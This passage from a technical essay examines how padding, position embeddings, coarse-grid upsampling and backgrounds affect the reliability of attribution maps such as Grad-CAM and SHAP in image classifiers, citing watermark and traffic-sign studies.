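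There is some evidence that classifiers both encode location and rely on it. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) reports that at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks detect padding. Padding changes the starting probability of most classes and mainly serves as evidence against fine-grained ones, such as kinds of animals.

Location can be a legitimate cue, since skies are usually at the top of a photograph and sofas at the bottom. But a network trained on few images may learn coincidental links between location and class. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a ResNet-50 on 50 ImageNet photographs per class. Switching to the wider padding, which hides location, raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full training set, the two kinds of padding performed about equally well. Small classes in an imbalanced dataset may therefore be especially prone to accidental location shortcuts.

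### Blind spots and corner pixels

Padding can also make a network miss a feature in certain places. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, studied a traffic light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of 7%. The score was high when they moved the scene up or down. The zeros used as padding at the border had produced lines in the feature maps. These lines spread inwards from layer to layer and raised the score for "background" in a band near the top. Padding with mirrored pixels instead of zeros made lights in this band detectable.

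Uneven padding affects image classifiers too. When a ResNet shrinks a standard 224-by-224 image, it effectively uses the zero padding only at the top and left. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on 225-by-225 inputs, which makes the padding even without adding image content, and accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%.

Pixels near the border also have fewer paths to the output. With zero padding, a 3-by-3 filter covers an interior pixel at nine positions and a corner pixel at only four, and the difference grows exponentially over the layers. A watermark in the corner may therefore affect the class score less than the same mark in the middle, and a lower map score would then be correct. Training can compensate with larger weights, so position alone does not show how much a network relies on the mark.

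### Position in vision transformers

A vision transformer ignores the order of a picture's parts when it compares them, so designers usually add a position embedding, a list of numbers that identifies each part's place. *Active Spatial Guidance*, a 2026 paper on training transformers without such signals, describes learned embeddings for absolute position as a strong and widely used baseline. A transformer with these embeddings need not infer location from the border. This may help explain why transformers lost the most accuracy in Suhail and Sethi's experiment, where the shortcut was position alone.

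Position is more useful for classification in some datasets than in others. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) contrasts EuroSAT, satellite images in which the relevant object can be anywhere, with SVHN, images of house numbers in which only the centre digit determines the label. If an SVHN image has a "7" in the centre and another beside it, an attribution map that gives both the same score is wrong, provided the classifier has learned the task. The paper also reports that the best type of position embedding varied with the dataset.

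Position embeddings also affect the maps. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to also track the contributions of position embeddings. Its maps cover whole objects, whereas the standard version highlights scattered patches. Maps based only on the position contributions did about as well as standard maps in tests that removed parts of the image. A standard map may therefore miss part of why a watermark in a particular corner matters.

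### Fixed and moving watermarks

Clark and colleagues repeated their watermark study with a mark that appeared in a random place in each image. The networks relied on it about as much as on the fixed mark. For networks trained on the 80/20 split, the AUROC was within 0.01 of the value for the fixed mark on all three test sets.

Whether the mark has a fixed place should affect the maps of unmarked images, where the absence of the mark is evidence for "cat". If the mark always appears in the same place, a correct map should highlight that place even though it is empty. If the mark can appear anywhere, the network has to check the whole picture for it, so the evidence is spread across the picture.

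A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 20% of the attribution is due to the mark's absence and the rest is spread evenly over the image. The fixed mark covers 12.1% of the pixels, so its area should get

$$\frac{0.20}{0.121} + 0.80 \approx 2.45$$

times the attribution of an average pixel. If the absence of a moving mark is spread evenly too, the ratio for any area is 1. No map could then point to a particular place as the reason for "cat".

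If the maps followed informativeness, marked and unmarked images should therefore differ less in score for the fixed mark than for the moving one. Clark and colleagues found similar score distributions for both marks, with high scores for visible marks and scores near 1 for unmarked images. A score near 1 on an unmarked image may be correct for the moving mark, but for the fixed mark it suggests that the maps miss evidence with a definite location. The results for the moving mark also show that the high scores for visible watermarks were not due to their fixed place near the top.

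The moving mark was a limited test of position, because the whole logo and its text had to fit inside the picture. Its possible positions probably overlapped a good deal, so its absence was less spread out than in the calculation. Clark and colleagues did not publish separate scores for each position, which would have shown whether the same mark scores differently at the centre and at the edge.

### Photographs that cannot affect the score

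A more direct test of the maps uses parts of the image that cannot influence the output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and ask which parts explain the class of one of them. In an ordinary grid, attribution to another photograph may be correct, because the fur of one dog, for example, can raise the class score for a different breed elsewhere in the grid.

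DiFull, a stricter test, runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own final classifier. The other three photographs cannot affect its class score, so any attribution to them is a false positive. To make the test harder, DiFull puts photographs of the same class in two opposite corners.

Gradient-based methods that score individual pixels were almost perfect on DiFull because the gradient is zero wherever a pixel has no connection to the output. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. But Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the same class, including the disconnected one.

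Grad-CAM can give the same score to two copies of a feature when only one affects the output, because it averages the gradient over all locations. Suppose an image has dogs in two corners, and a feature map responds to each dog's fur with a value of 1. If the output depends on only one of those quarters of the grid, the gradient might be 4 there and 0 in the other three, for an average of 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both responses by this average, so each dog scores 1. LayerCAM, a variant that keeps a separate gradient for each location, gives them 4 and 0.

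This problem is less likely in an ordinary ResNet, where the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the last feature maps. The gradient is therefore the same at every location, and averaging it loses no information. The problem is more likely in networks such as VGG16, whose later layers have separate weights for different locations. If such a network used a watermark in one corner and ignored an identical one in another, Grad-CAM could highlight both.

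A method can do well on DiFull and still be unreliable elsewhere. In ordinary grids, pixel-level gradient-based maps were nearly as likely to put positive attribution outside the correct photograph as inside it. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them to the last convolutional layer instead. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the end of the network.

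### The blur of a coarse grid

One drawback of working at a late layer is that the coarse map must be enlarged. Rao and colleagues found that enlarging it moved some attribution across the boundaries between photographs, even for methods that correctly assigned none to the disconnected photographs.

The blur can also make a feature's score depend on its exact position. On a Grad-CAM grid with cells of 16 by 16 pixels, a watermark of the same size can fill one cell exactly. If the watermark moves eight pixels right and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four cells. If each cell's score is proportional to the area of the mark inside it, ignoring the smoothing from enlargement, each of those four cells gets a quarter of the score that the single cell had.

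| Position of the watermark | Average score inside the mark | Share of attribution inside the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fills one cell | 1 | 100% |
| Straddles four cells | 0.25 | 25% |

The network relies on the watermark equally in both positions. Real differences should be smaller, because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the picture. Yang and Kim paste objects at random positions in BAM, so such errors largely average out there. But a logo that is always in the same place gets the same distortion in every image.

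Blur can also improve a map by cancelling noise. When Rao and colleagues smoothed the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients on a VGG11, the maps located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM did. But their filter was 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel grid, and a filter that wide would blur a small watermark into its surroundings.

### Traffic signs and their surroundings

If a map puts attribution outside an object, developers often suspect that the classifier relies on the background. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six computer-generated datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 classes and 500 training images per class. In three datasets, the background matches the sign. For example, a wildlife warning appears in the countryside. In the other three, the background is random.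 Within each group of three, one dataset shows the signs from the front, one has medium variation in camera angle and one has high variation.

They trained three convolutional networks on each dataset and computed maps with Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP that scores patches of 32 by 32 pixels. All test images had matching backgrounds and a frontal view. The table shows the percentage of positive attribution outside the sign, first for networks trained with random backgrounds and then for those trained with matching ones.

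| Method and network | Frontal | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ConvNeXt-Small | 34.1 / 36.7 | 34.6 / 36.7 | 35.6 / 36.1 |
| SHAP, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 36.4 / 38.1 | 36.4 / 37.5 | 35.7 / 37.1 |
| SHAP, ResNet50 | 25.8 / 26.9 | 26.4 / 27.0 | 26.3 / 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Small | 45.3 / 41.3 | 37.3 / 41.2 | 43.9 / 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 18.5 / 31.3 | 18.4 / 29.9 | 15.6 / 23.3 |
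| Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 8.6 / 8.0 | 8.0 / 8.4 |

In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the background received more attribution after training with matching backgrounds. The increase was at most 2.6 points with SHAP but reached 12.8 points with Grad-CAM. Sielemann and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals based on 16,400 test images, but each value comes from a single trained network. Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain some of the smaller changes and the three reversals.

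Camera variation had no clear effect, although Sielemann and colleagues had expected it to increase attribution around the sign's edge. The camera settings changed the viewing angle rather than systematically moving the sign around the picture, so the study does not test the effects of padding.

The networks' accuracy depended very little on the background. With frontal views, a ConvNeXt-Small trained on matching backgrounds scored 99.89% on test images with matching backgrounds and 99.80% on those with random ones. When trained on random backgrounds, it scored 99.88% and 99.83%, respectively. Yet SHAP placed about a third of this network's positive attribution outside the sign, even when the training backgrounds were random and so carried no information about the class.

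Attribution on the background can be correct, because the background can affect a class score without changing the predicted class, and a network needs the contrast with the background to recognise a sign's outline. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the share of attribution on the sign rose by 2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The outline no longer helped to distinguish the classes, which may explain the rise. But these networks also had only 25 classes to learn instead of 82, so the simpler task may have contributed.

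The share of attribution that falls on the sign also depends on the sign's size, because the measure does not correct for area. Triangular signs had the lowest share and rectangular signs the highest, perhaps partly because a triangle fills less of the picture. Patches that overlap the sign's edge add more error. A large background share is therefore not enough to show that the classifier relies on a shortcut.
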